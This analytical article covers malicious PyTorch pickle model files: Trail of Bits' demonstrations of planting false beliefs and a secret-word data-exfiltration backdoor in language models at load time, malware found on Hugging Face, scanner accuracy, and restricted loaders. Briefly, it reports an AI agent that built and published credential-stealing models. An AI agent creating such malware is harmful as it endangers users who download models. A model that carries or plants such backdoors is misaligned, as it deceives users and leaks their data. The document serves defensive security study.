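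In the first of three demonstrations, Trail of Bits found a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, that made it treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact. The researchers used a modified version of Rank One Model Editing, a method for changing particular facts in a model while leaving its other knowledge intact. They then added code to the original model's pickle that made this change during loading. Because the change involved few weights, it could add less than 0.1% to the file's size. Whether the code made the change depended on the computer's time zone, so a trial load on one computer would not show how the same file behaves on another.

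In the second demonstration, the added code left the weights unchanged but recorded the private data that users gave the model, and returned all of it when a request included a secret word. An attacker can retrieve the data by submitting a document to the application like any other customer, without access to the victim's network. In the third, the code added malicious links to a model's summaries of web pages.

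These attacks change the model only in memory, so comparing files cannot reveal the change, as Trail of Bits notes. Trail of Bits also says the attacks leave no trace on disk, but the code that alters the model is still in a pickle, where a reader with a disassembler can look for it. That code may not be in the model's own pickle, because any pickle loaded into the same program can corrupt a model that came from a clean file, as Trail of Bits points out. Small extra files are therefore more important than they look, such as the pickled training settings that Kellas and colleagues found beside fine-tuned safetensors models.

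In the second part of the article, Trail of Bits describes code that copies itself into later versions of the model. A user who fine-tunes and saves an infected model could pass the code on to others without knowing it was there.

Trail of Bits presented all of this as research and did not report finding it in use. The malicious pickles researchers have described finding on Hugging Face attacked the computer instead.

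### Malicious pickles found on Hugging Face

In February 2024 the software company JFrog said it had found about 100 models on Hugging Face with code that ran when someone loaded them. The news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% were built with PyTorch and the rest with TensorFlow Keras, another machine-learning library. Keras models can also run code, through a feature for custom layers.

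The figure of 100 is hard to interpret. JFrog writes in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that it counted only models with real, harmful payloads (the code that an attacker wants to run). Later in the article, it writes that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding security flaws. One example just opens the calculator on a Mac. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) puts the number of truly malicious models at ten.

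One of the ten was goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user named baller423. When someone loaded it, the code checked the computer's operating system and opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands. The connection went to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which made JFrog suspect that researchers were behind it. The user's models soon disappeared, but the same code turned up with other addresses in models from an account named star23. At least one of these models came with a warning not to download it.

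JFrog tried to find out what the people behind the model would do with a victim. Its researchers set up an isolated computer with fake passwords and the programs a data scientist would use, and connected it to the address in the code. The connection closed after a day, and nobody had sent a command. Users had reported a different star23 model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took these reports to mean that the users were victims, but they may instead have reported the model after reading its code or seeing a warning.

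Zhao and colleagues searched more systematically. They built a detection program, MalHug, and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It scanned 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,800. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. The malicious models and dataset scripts they found dated from March 2022 to June 2024, with the largest share from the first half of 2024. The count of malicious models may be too low, because the researchers could not download models with restricted access and their list of dangerous functions may have gaps.

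Zhao and colleagues reviewed the code in their 91 models by hand and sorted it mainly into remote control, theft of sensitive information, and proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible. Some of the models would harm nobody. Their examples include ten models from the account star23, which connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. JFrog had already reported models from this account, so the two totals overlap and should not be added together. Another example, a program that steals passwords from the Chrome browser, was in a script for loading a dataset, not in a pickle.

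ReversingLabs found two more models in early 2025. Both contained a reverse shell that adapted to the operating system, and Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either one. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. The models did not imitate any popular model, and the researchers thought they looked like a test of a new technique. They also found that PyTorch's normal loading function could not open the files as uploaded, so most users would probably have seen an error. The code could still run if someone unpacked the files and loaded the pickles directly.

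The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, look more like preparation for a real attack. Rapid7, another security company, found four .pth files from one Hugging Face account and analysed three. All three ran commands that fetched further programs from the internet, and one downloaded its main program from the same Hugging Face repository. That program was a Linux backdoor built with VShell, a tool for controlling computers remotely. VShell began as a tool for testing companies' defences, but criminals and suspected state-backed groups have also used it. Two of the .pth files were only 495 bytes long, far too small for a useful model. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and Rapid7 does not mention any victims.

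These reports show that people have uploaded pickles with working attack code to Hugging Face. They do not identify anyone who lost data or control of a computer by loading one, except possibly the star23 users, whose experience is unclear. The Ars Technica headline that the code "backdoored user devices" goes further than the evidence JFrog published. There may still be victims, since someone whose passwords leaked this way might never connect the leak with a model file.

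Several attacks from 2026 used other kinds of files. In May, a fake copy of an OpenAI model with a script that installed a password-stealing program reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). The page showed about 244,000 downloads, but the attackers had probably inflated this number. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in a search of 3.27 million repositories. The main group hid malware in GGUF files, a format for running language models on one's own computer. The victims in the title are downloads, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malware. In November, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials through their configuration files. According to ThreatRoundup's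 *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent tested its first model on its own machine and published its own keys, and JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

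## Scanning a file before opening it

A patient reader can inspect one pickle with a disassembler, but this is impractical for a hub with over a million models or for someone who downloads a new model every week. Scanners are programs that automate part of this work. They examine a model file before anyone loads it and report whether its contents look dangerous.

### Comparing imports with a list

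Most scanners check a file without running the pickles inside it. They find each pickle, list the globals it imports, and compare those names with a list that the scanner's developers wrote in advance.

Scanners use different kinds of lists to check a pickle's imports. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, raises an alert when a pickle imports something on its denylist, such as `os.system`. Fickling, when used as a scanner, raises an alert for any import that is not on its allowlist. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, has both a denylist and an allowlist, and some imports are on neither.

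The choice between a denylist and an allowlist matters even for the toy network. None of its three imports belongs on a denylist. But according to Qin and colleagues, Fickling's default allowlist covers only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so Fickling would flag at least the two PyTorch imports in an ordinary state dict.

Trail of Bits argues that allowlists are still the better approach. A complete denylist would have to name every dangerous function in virtually every Python library, which nobody can do. An allowlist only has to cover what harmless models use, and the company found that most of the popular models on Hugging Face use the same few imports. It therefore wrote a longer allowlist for machine learning from the imports in 3,000 pickles. By its rules, a safe import cannot do any of the following:

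- run code, or lead to code running, in any form
- read or set the attributes or items of an object
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory
- start another round of deserialisation

In the company's own test, this list caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the clean ones.

### What the labels on Hugging Face mean

Hugging Face scans files when people upload them and shows the results on the file's page. The documentation page *Pickle Scanning* describes a display that lists a pickle's imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, but warns that it does not cover pickle attacks. The results also include scans by outside companies. *Third-party scanner* introduces JFrog's scanner, which aims to reduce false alarms because code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and a second page with the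 same title covers Protect AI's scanner, Guardian.

Qin and colleagues recorded the pickle scan's labels for the popular recent repositories in their sample. Of the files that might contain a pickle, 8,859 had a valid result:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The labels seem to follow from PickleScan's two lists. "Safe" means that the scanner recognised every import it found as harmless. The scanner may still have missed a pickle in the file, and it does not check the weights, so the road-sign classifier with a backdoor would be labelled "safe" if it were saved as a plain state dict.

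"Caution" appears to mean that at least one import is on neither list. A third of the scanned files have this label, so the label alone is weak evidence of a problem. The hub flagged suspicious imports in Flair's popular model for finding names in English text. Kellas and colleagues went through the model's operations, checked them against the Flair library's source code, and concluded that the model is harmless.

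"Unsafe" means that the file imports something on the denylist, as CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains. Qin and colleagues read all 21 of these files and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. The sample contains only popular repositories, so it doesn't show that the label is always wrong. The files in which Rapid7 found a working backdoor also had a warning on the hub.

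A missing label means nothing either way. In the same sample, 685 pickles, about one in fourteen, had no valid scan result.

Hugging Face says in its documentation that the scan is not foolproof, that the company maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis without auditing Python packages, and that users remain responsible for checking their files.

### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues ran the three scanners on the 706 harmless files they had read by hand and on nine test attacks of their own. The false-alarm rates below count only the harmless files that each scanner could read.

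| Scanner | List | Files it could read | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706 files (25.1%). ModelScan looks much more accurate, and it raised no false alarms on files the hub had left unscanned. But it could not read almost a third of the collection, and a user who sees no alert may not realize the file was never scanned.

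Fickling's result is hard to reconcile with Trail of Bits' claim that the scanner clears 99% of clean files. The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested different lists, since Qin and colleagues describe the short default list and Trail of Bits tested the longer one for machine learning. Trail of Bits' test was also fairly easy, because the clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the allowlist, and the company made the malicious files by adding attack code to clean ones.

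Other tests disagree just as much. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) compared several scanners. PickleScan flagged all 648 harmless files in the paper's own collection, but only about 7% of the harmless files in a collection that Kellas and colleagues had put together. The results for ModelScan conflict on nearly the same files. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 16 of 252 harmless models and missed 9 of 84 malicious ones, while Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged everything. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue in ModelScan's output as an alert, and the two groups may have read that output differently.

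A scanner's published false-alarm rate depends on its settings and the files it was tested on. Someone who scans mostly plain state dicts will see far fewer false alarms than someone who scans YOLO models.

### Two causes of error

The main cause of false alarms is that harmless and malicious files use some of the same globals. The best example is `getattr`, a built-in Python function that takes an object and a name and returns the part of the object with that name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function without importing it directly, so all three scanners flag it. Qin and colleagues looked at what `getattr` and similar functions do in harmless models:

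| Model | Flagged global | What the pickle uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | `getattr` | finding the function that runs one part of the network |
| a fine-tuned language model | `getattr` | looking up fixed training options, such as how often to save |
| a model from the weather centre ECMWF | `functools.partial` | preparing standard layers with some settings filled in |

A scanner that only compares function names cannot tell a harmless use of `getattr` from an attack, because the two differ in the arguments and in what happens to the result. The Transformers library, which many people use for language models, writes `getattr` into the small file of training settings that it saves beside a model. These files are very common, so they cause many warnings.

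The other cause of error is that a scanner may not read a file the way PyTorch does. Each scanner uses its own code, rather than PyTorch's, to find the pickles inside an archive. Where the two differ, the scanner may fail, or it may check one part of the file while PyTorch loads another. `pickletools` accidentally makes the second error with old stacked files.

Several groups, including Trail of Bits, Kellas and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues, have made malicious test files that existing scanners could not read or passed as harmless. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that a file is safe if an attacker has already tested it on those scanners.

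### DITTO follows each call

DITTO, the program that Qin and colleagues built, addresses both causes. It doesn't need its own rules for finding pickles because it lets PyTorch, or whichever library the file is for, open the file in the usual way. Just before the library would run a pickle, DITTO sends it to its own version of the pickle machine instead.

This machine carries out the routine opcodes. When it reaches an import, call or alteration that involves a global outside PyTorch's allowlist, it does not carry it out. It puts a placeholder on the stack with a record of what would have happened. For the YOLO model in the table above, the record would look roughly like this:

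| Step in the pickle | What DITTO records |
|---|---|
| import `getattr` | placeholder 1: the function `getattr` |
| REDUCE | placeholder 2: the result of calling placeholder 1 with a part of the network and the text 'forward' |

Nothing has run, but a reader can now see both the function and its arguments. An import outside the allowlist is only a reason to look closer, and DITTO does not treat it as proof that the file is malicious.

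A full record can run to thousands of steps, so DITTO works backwards from each suspicious step and keeps only the steps that supplied something to it. This reduced the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, it reduced 258 steps to two. The first imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and the second called it with a piece of code to run.

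DITTO then sends the shortened record to a large language model, with instructions that a harmless model should only call functions to load its structure and weights, and that anything else is malicious. The language model describes how the file uses each suspicious global, and answers "likely benign" or "likely malicious" with reasons.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It read all of them, missed no malicious file, and raised seven false alarms on average over three runs, a rate of 0.7%. They report an F1 score of 0.966. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, and 1 is a perfect score:

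F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

With 92 files caught, 7 false alarms and none missed, the F1 score is 184 ÷ 191, or 0.963. The 7 is rounded from 20 false alarms over three runs, and using the exact average of 6.67 gives 0.965. The small remaining difference from the reported score may come from averaging the three runs' scores. ModelScan did best among the older scanners on the same files, with 0.776.

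The result depends heavily on the language model. Qin and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then repeated the test with two others and with the shortening step turned off:

| Version of DITTO | False alarms | Missed attacks | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (standard) | 7 | 0 | 0.966 |
| the same, with the full record | 50 | 0 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 |
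| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The 24 missed files were proofs of concept with harmless commands, such as displaying a message, and GPT-4.1-nano classified them as benign. Someone receiving a model file would want to know that it runs commands at all, even if that label is arguably correct.

In 7 of the standard version's 20 false alarms, the language model correctly described the file as harmless and then labelled it malicious. In the other 13, the record had too little information to show that an unusual step was harmless, and the language model gave the cautious answer.

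There are good reasons to expect worse results on other files. The program's developers tested it themselves, and problems with 715 of the test files had guided its design. Nine of the 92 malicious files were their own, and the rest came from a collection by Kellas and colleagues that mixes real attacks with made-up ones. Catching all 92 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% even if they were a random sample of attacks, which they are not.

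The language model reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence it. DITTO caught such an attack in its developers' preliminary test, but a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. The record of steps is more dependable than the verdict, because DITTO produces it without the language model, and a person can check it. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the older scanners, and in the tested setup it sends part of the file's contents to an outside company.

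### SafePickle counts opcodes

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, classifies a file only by how often each opcode occurs, ignoring the names of globals. For example, the 17-byte pickle of `{'a': 1}` has eight opcodes, of which BINPUT makes up 25% and the other six kinds 12.5% each. The researchers trained several standard classifiers on lists of these percentages, using 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face that they had labelled by hand. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

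Because SafePickle uses only opcode percentages, it needs no list of names and is fast, with a reported time of under a millisecond per file. But the percentages don't show which function a file calls or what text it passes, which a human reader would check first. A pickle that calls `print` on one piece of text and a pickle that calls `os.system` on another can have identical opcodes, and so identical percentages. SafePickle can only work to the extent that malicious files are built differently from harmless ones, for instance because they are much shorter or have extra instructions attached.

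On files held back from training, SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. Its reported F1 is 0.90, against 0.63 for PickleScan, the best existing scanner, but the two scores are not comparable. PickleScan's score counts only malicious files, while SafePickle's appears to average the scores for malicious and harmless files. The percentages fit a test in which SafePickle caught 14 of 16 malicious files and cleared 126 of 130 harmless ones. By the formula above, that gives an F1 of 0.82 for malicious files, and averaging this with the equivalent score for harmless files gives 0.90. SafePickle is still ahead on this test, by 0.82 to 0.63, but by less than the paper suggests.

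SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. On the collection from Kellas and colleagues, its trained random forest caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones, while PickleScan caught 97% and cleared 93%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.81 for SafePickle on this collection, but SafePickle's rates give about 0.59 for the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files. Both figures are below PickleScan's 0.87.

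SafePickle did catch all nine evasive test files rebuilt from earlier research, while the older scanners missed most of them. This is a real advantage, but SafePickle also flagged four in ten harmless files in a new collection, and a program that flags so many files will catch many unusual ones for that reason alone. The data is public, but the code is proprietary, so others would have to rebuild the program to check it.

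### Why most alarms are false

A scanner can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because malicious files are rare. Take the 9,544 pickles in the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues counted, and suppose that ten of them are malicious. The true number is unknown, and ten is only for illustration. Suppose also that the scanner catches all ten. The other 9,534 files are harmless, and the number of false alarms is 9,534 times the false-alarm rate:

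| | At PickleScan's 25.1% | At DITTO's 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2,393 | 67 |
| Correct alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged file is malicious | 10 ÷ 2,403 = 0.4% | 10 ÷ 77 = 13% |

At PickleScan's false-positive rate, about one flagged file in 240 is malicious, compared with about one in eight at DITTO's. If checking a flagged file takes five minutes, checking them all would take 200 hours with PickleScan and about six and a half with DITTO. Fickling's false-positive rate was 99.5% in the same test as DITTO, and at that rate a flagged file would be no more likely to be malicious than one picked at random.

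There may be fewer than ten malicious files among these 9,544. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, one malicious model in 7,800, there would be roughly one, and only about one in 68 of DITTO's alarms would be correct.

DITTO looks much better in its own test, where 92 of 1,051 files were malicious, almost 9%, so about 93% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates and only ten malicious files among 9,544, its F1 score would fall from 0.96 to 0.23. The false-alarm rate is therefore a better first measure than the F1 score for comparing scanners for use on a hub.

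These percentages apply when the receiver knows only that a scanner flagged the file, but the receiver usually knows more. For example, a warning about `getattr` in a YOLO model from its original publisher is very probably false, while a warning about `os.system` in a 495-byte file shared as a model by a new account is probably right.

### Reading a scan report

The first thing to check in a scan report is whether the scanner read the file. "No issues found" is meaningful only if the scanner read the pickle that PyTorch will load, and a file whose scan failed should be treated as unscanned.

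After that, the most useful information is the list of imports, and it should match the library that made the model. Kellas and colleagues counted the different globals that popular models from 16 libraries import. Some of their results:

| Library | What its models do | Models examined | Different imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER | find names and other terms in text | 17 | 3 |
| sentence-transformers | compare the meanings of sentences | 76 | 5 |
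| PyAnnote | tell speakers apart in recordings | 14 | 18 |
| YOLOv5 | find objects in pictures | 12 | 28 |
| Flair | process text | 18 | 34 |
| YOLOv11 | find objects in pictures | 51 | 63 |

The 76 sentence-transformers models store plain weights, so they needed only five imports between them. Such a file should import `OrderedDict`, one or more storage types such as `FloatStorage`, and PyTorch functions whose names begin with `_rebuild_`. Number types, `torch.Size` and `_codecs.encode` are also ordinary. If the model's documentation describes plain weights, any other import the scan lists needs an explanation.

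Flair and YOLO files contain whole objects, so a long list of names is normal, and most of them should come from the library itself or from well-known packages such as NumPy. For any other name, the receiver has to find out what the function does and what arguments the pickle gives it. PickleScan and ModelScan report only the name, so the receiver has to look for the arguments in Fickling's output or the disassembly. Trail of Bits' four conditions are a good test for an unfamiliar function. YOLO files use `getattr`, which fails the second condition, so a YOLO model can never pass on names alone and someone has to look at the arguments.

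If the scanner read the whole file and every import is on the short list for plain weights, the receiver can reasonably stop there, because more reading is unlikely to turn up hostile code. If an import runs commands or text as code, as `os.system`, `subprocess` and `eval` do, the receiver should reject the file without trying to work out what its author intended, because plain weights don't need such imports. The receiver should also reject a file that no scanner can read.

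The cases in between can take a long time to review. Kellas and colleagues had to study the Flair library's source code to clear one model, and they note that few users could do this for every model they download. If the repository also has a safetensors copy of the weights, or another publisher offers the same model as a plain state dict, switching to that file is usually quicker than finishing the review.

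## Loading a pickle with restricted permissions

A scanner can only flag a suspicious file, while a restricted loader enforces rules as the file loads. It executes the pickle's instructions but blocks every global outside an allowlist, so a call to `os.system` should fail even if every scanner missed it.

### PyTorch's weights_only loader

PyTorch has included a restricted loader since version 1.13, released in late 2022. At first, users had to turn it on by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. It became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Kellas and colleagues date this change to November 2024, about two months too early.

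With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own unpickler instead of Python's. It works through the same opcodes, but instead of importing whatever module the pickle names, as Python's does, it looks up each name in a short list of functions and classes, mainly those needed for a state dict of plain tensors.

The table compares the two on the toy network's state dict and on the `Greeting` object that displays "hello", assuming that someone saved both with `torch.save`:

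| File | Opcode | Python's unpickler | PyTorch's restricted loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| toy network | GLOBAL 'collections OrderedDict' | imports the class | finds the class on its list |
| toy network | REDUCE | creates the dictionary | creates the dictionary |
| Greeting | GLOBAL '\_\_builtin\_\_ print' | imports `print` | stops with an error that names `print` |
| Greeting | REDUCE | displays "hello" | never gets this far |

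Python's unpickler may run an attacker's code before a load fails with an error, whereas the restricted loader can run only functions on its list of allowed functions.

The restricted loader also largely avoids a weakness of scanners, which may check one part of an archive while PyTorch loads another. With the restricted loader, the same program checks the pickle and rebuilds the model.

The default applies only when the calling program doesn't choose a setting itself. A program can pass `weights_only=False` or supply its own pickle module, and the person running it may not know. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` before starting the program applies the restrictions to every `torch.load` call regardless. A similar variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, removes them from calls that don't specify `weights_only`, so it is worth checking that it isn't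 set. Both variables affect only `torch.load`, so they don't restrict a library that calls `pickle.load` directly.

### What to do after a refusal

The error message includes the name of the refused global and two ways to load the file anyway. The user can also decide not to load it.

| Choice | How | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the refused global | `add_safe_globals` or `safe_globals` | that function or class, whatever arguments the file gives it |
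| Turn the restrictions off | `weights_only=False` | the file's author and anyone who could have changed the file since |
| Decline the file | look for another copy | nothing in this file |

Allowing a global requires reading some code, but not trusting the file's author. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of `MyTensor`, a custom tensor class. The loader refuses a file containing a `MyTensor` until the programmer adds the class to the allowlist, and the documentation tells the programmer to check first that the class is safe to load from an arbitrary checkpoint. The check must cover arbitrary checkpoints because the file's author chooses the class's arguments and saved state. If a class opens whatever file its saved state names, an attacker can make it open any file the user can open.

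The check is easy for a NumPy number type but much harder for `getattr`, which YOLO models use, because `getattr` can fetch functions that are not on the list. Such a route can be short, as Kellas and colleagues showed when they got past a scanner by reaching `os.system` through PyTorch's own `torch.serialization` module. Even if the restricted loader blocked the call to the fetched function, the pickle might store the function in the loaded model in place of an ordinary method, and the user's program could call it later.

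Users who allow a global can limit how long the permission lasts. `add_safe_globals` keeps the permission until the program ends or clears the list. `safe_globals` applies only to a marked block of code, so a permission given for one file does not carry over to the next.

Turning the restrictions off lets the file do anything an ordinary pickle can. This is reasonable for a checkpoint that the user saved last month on the same machine. PyTorch's developers also recommend it for old checkpoints that contain a whole network object, but following that advice with a stranger's checkpoint means trusting the stranger. The error message contains a warning about this, but also a statement that loading without restrictions "will likely succeed", which makes turning them off the most tempting choice for someone in a hurry.

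A user who declines to load a pickle loses little if the model is also available in a safer format, but much more if it exists only as a pickle of whole Python objects.

### How many models the loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues estimated how often users face this choice. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their survey, listed each model's imports with Fickling, and compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. They could not download or trace the models in 74 repositories. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the loader would reject. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

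The 74 missing repositories could change the figure only a little. The share of all 1,500 repositories with a refused file would be 14.6% if the loader accepted every file in the missing ones, and 19.5% if it refused at least one file in each.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 219 models are actually unusable with the restrictions on. The study counted a repository if any of its pickles failed, even one that a user might not need. The 36 refused globals came mostly from NumPy and Transformers, and someone who only wants to run a model can ignore the pickled training settings that Transformers saves beside it. The study may also have counted some files as acceptable that the loader would refuse, because a list of imports leaves out types that Python builds during loading.

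The loader's refusals of harmless models are concentrated in a few libraries. In a separate test with 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, PyTorch's loader accepted all 157 models from twelve libraries and refused all 95 from the other four (Flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11). Users of sentence-transformers may never see a refusal, while users of YOLO would see one every time if their library left the restrictions on.

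Some libraries, including Flair, turn the restrictions off. A user who follows the instructions for a popular Flair model calls `SequenceTagger.load`, which loads the file without restrictions and without showing an error or asking for confirmation. According to Kellas and colleagues, library developers do this for convenience and under pressure from users. PyTorch's safer default does not protect these users. They can set an environment variable that forces restricted loading, but then the model fails to load.

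### Flaws in the loader itself

An allowlist protects the user only if the program that enforces it has no serious bugs. Ji'an Zhou has reported two serious flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader:

| | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 April 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Affected versions | 2.5.1 and earlier | all before 2.10.0 |
| Fixed in | 2.6.0 | 2.10.0 |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
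| What a malicious file can do | run commands | corrupt memory, and possibly run code |

The severity scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them means little.

The 2025 flaw let a malicious file run commands even when the user had set `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. In the original report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Zhou pointed out that people chose this setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. The fix had been available for almost three months when the flaw became public, so anyone who had updated to 2.6.0 was protected. The entry also lists versions older than 1.13, which did not have the setting and ran any pickle without restriction.

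The 2026 flaw was different because an attacker did not need a forbidden function. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reports that the loader let a pickle apply the SETITEM and SETITEMS opcodes, which add entries to a dictionary, to objects that were not dictionaries. This could write data into the wrong part of memory.

The other was the size of each storage. In the toy network, the pickle declares that `data/0` holds eight numbers of four bytes each, and the part is 32 bytes long. An attacker could change the declared count to 8,000 without adding any data. A loader that didn't check the count would treat 32,000 bytes of memory as belonging to the tensor, though all but the first 32 might hold something else.

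Turning memory corruption into working attack code usually takes skill. GCVE (2026), another database of flaws, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication. CISA had no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaw but rated its potential impact as "total". The assessment would not cover any attacks since then.

Old versions of PyTorch remain in use long after a fix comes out. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two releases of the Linux distribution, as vulnerable. Version 1.13.1 also predates the change that made restricted loading the default, so its `torch.load` runs any pickle unless the user asks for restrictions. Anyone relying on the restricted loader should first check that `torch.__version__` is 2.10.0 or later.

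PyTorch has had at least one later flaw in how it loads files. *CVE-2026-4538 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a deserialisation flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0 for which attack code is public. It affects the component that loads .pt2 files, a separate format for exported models, and NVD does not describe it as a flaw in the `weights_only` loader. DepScope, a site that collects bug reports, still listed it as open in August 2026. DepScope's 43 entries for PyTorch included no further flaw in the restricted loader. This is only mildly reassuring, since one person found both of the known flaws and few others may have looked as hard.

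Even without such bugs, according to PyTorch's documentation, the loader does not protect against denial of service, in which a file makes the program crash, hang or use up the computer's memory. PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption but say it may still be possible.

A file can also be dangerous after it loads successfully. The documentation gives the example of a sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only some numbers and their positions. Suppose a program builds a sparse tensor with 100 places from a list of positions in the file, and the file's author included position 5,000,000. The list is an ordinary tensor, so the loader accepts it. If the program does not check the positions, it may read or write memory far outside the tensor.

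### PickleBall writes an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's list is short because it has to suit all users. A user who loads only Flair models could safely use a longer list containing Flair's classes, but someone has to write it. PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, produces such a list from a library's source code before anyone opens a model.

The user tells PickleBall which library the model needs and which class the loaded model should have. PickleBall then works out what a pickle of that class could need. It keeps two lists: globals that a pickle may import, and globals that it may also call. The method is easiest to follow on the made-up library from *PICKLEBALL* described earlier, in which a `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of the class `Tensor`:

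| Class examined | Does it define `__reduce__`? | Added to the lists | What PickleBall examines next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | no | `Model`, import only | `Tensor`, the class of its attribute |
| `Tensor` | yes, returning `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor`, import and call | nothing, because its argument is plain text |

If `Model` had subclasses, PickleBall would examine those too. It examines each class only once, so the process always ends. The analysis took 9 to 30 seconds for the 16 real libraries in the study, and it needs repeating only when the library's code changes.

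During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. If a pickle imports something that is not on them, PickleBall puts a harmless placeholder on the stack and raises an error only if something later uses it, whereas PyTorch's loader stops at once. If an attacker's pickle imports `os.system`, for example, the error comes when the pickle tries to call it. PickleBall also prevents a pickle from changing a function's recorded name, because an attacker could otherwise disguise an import-only function as one that the pickle may call.

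The placeholders help because the lists are incomplete. Python lets a program attach any object to a model after creating it, and source code does not always show this. For example, twelve Flair models contained training records whose classes PickleBall had missed. The models still loaded and worked because nothing used the records.

### Which models PickleBall loaded

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on the same 252 harmless models. A model passed if it loaded without an error and produced the same output for a test input as it did after an unrestricted load.

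| Library | Models | Accepted by PyTorch's loader | Passed with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| the other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall outperforms PyTorch's loader only on the four libraries whose models that loader rejects. It made Flair models usable with restricted permissions, but most YOLO models still failed.

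Of the 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues attribute the YOLO failures to inconsistent names. For instance, one pickle refers to the class `models.common.Conv`, while PickleBall's list contains the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead say the YOLO models fail because they use customised and potentially harmful globals, such as `getattr`, to rebuild parts of the network.

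If name matching is the only problem, improving it could raise PickleBall's success rate to about 97%. If the models need `getattr`, a loader that accepts them also has to let every other file use `getattr`. Both problems may occur in the same file.

Four of the seven other failures, in one Flair model and three PyAnnote models, happened because the loading code used extra information that a program had attached after creating the model. Another PyAnnote model failed because it needed a class that the library keeps only for old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded, but they opened another pickle when the test used them to generate speech, and PickleBall blocked a call in that pickle. PyTorch's loader appears to do better on MeloTTS only because its test ended once the model had loaded.

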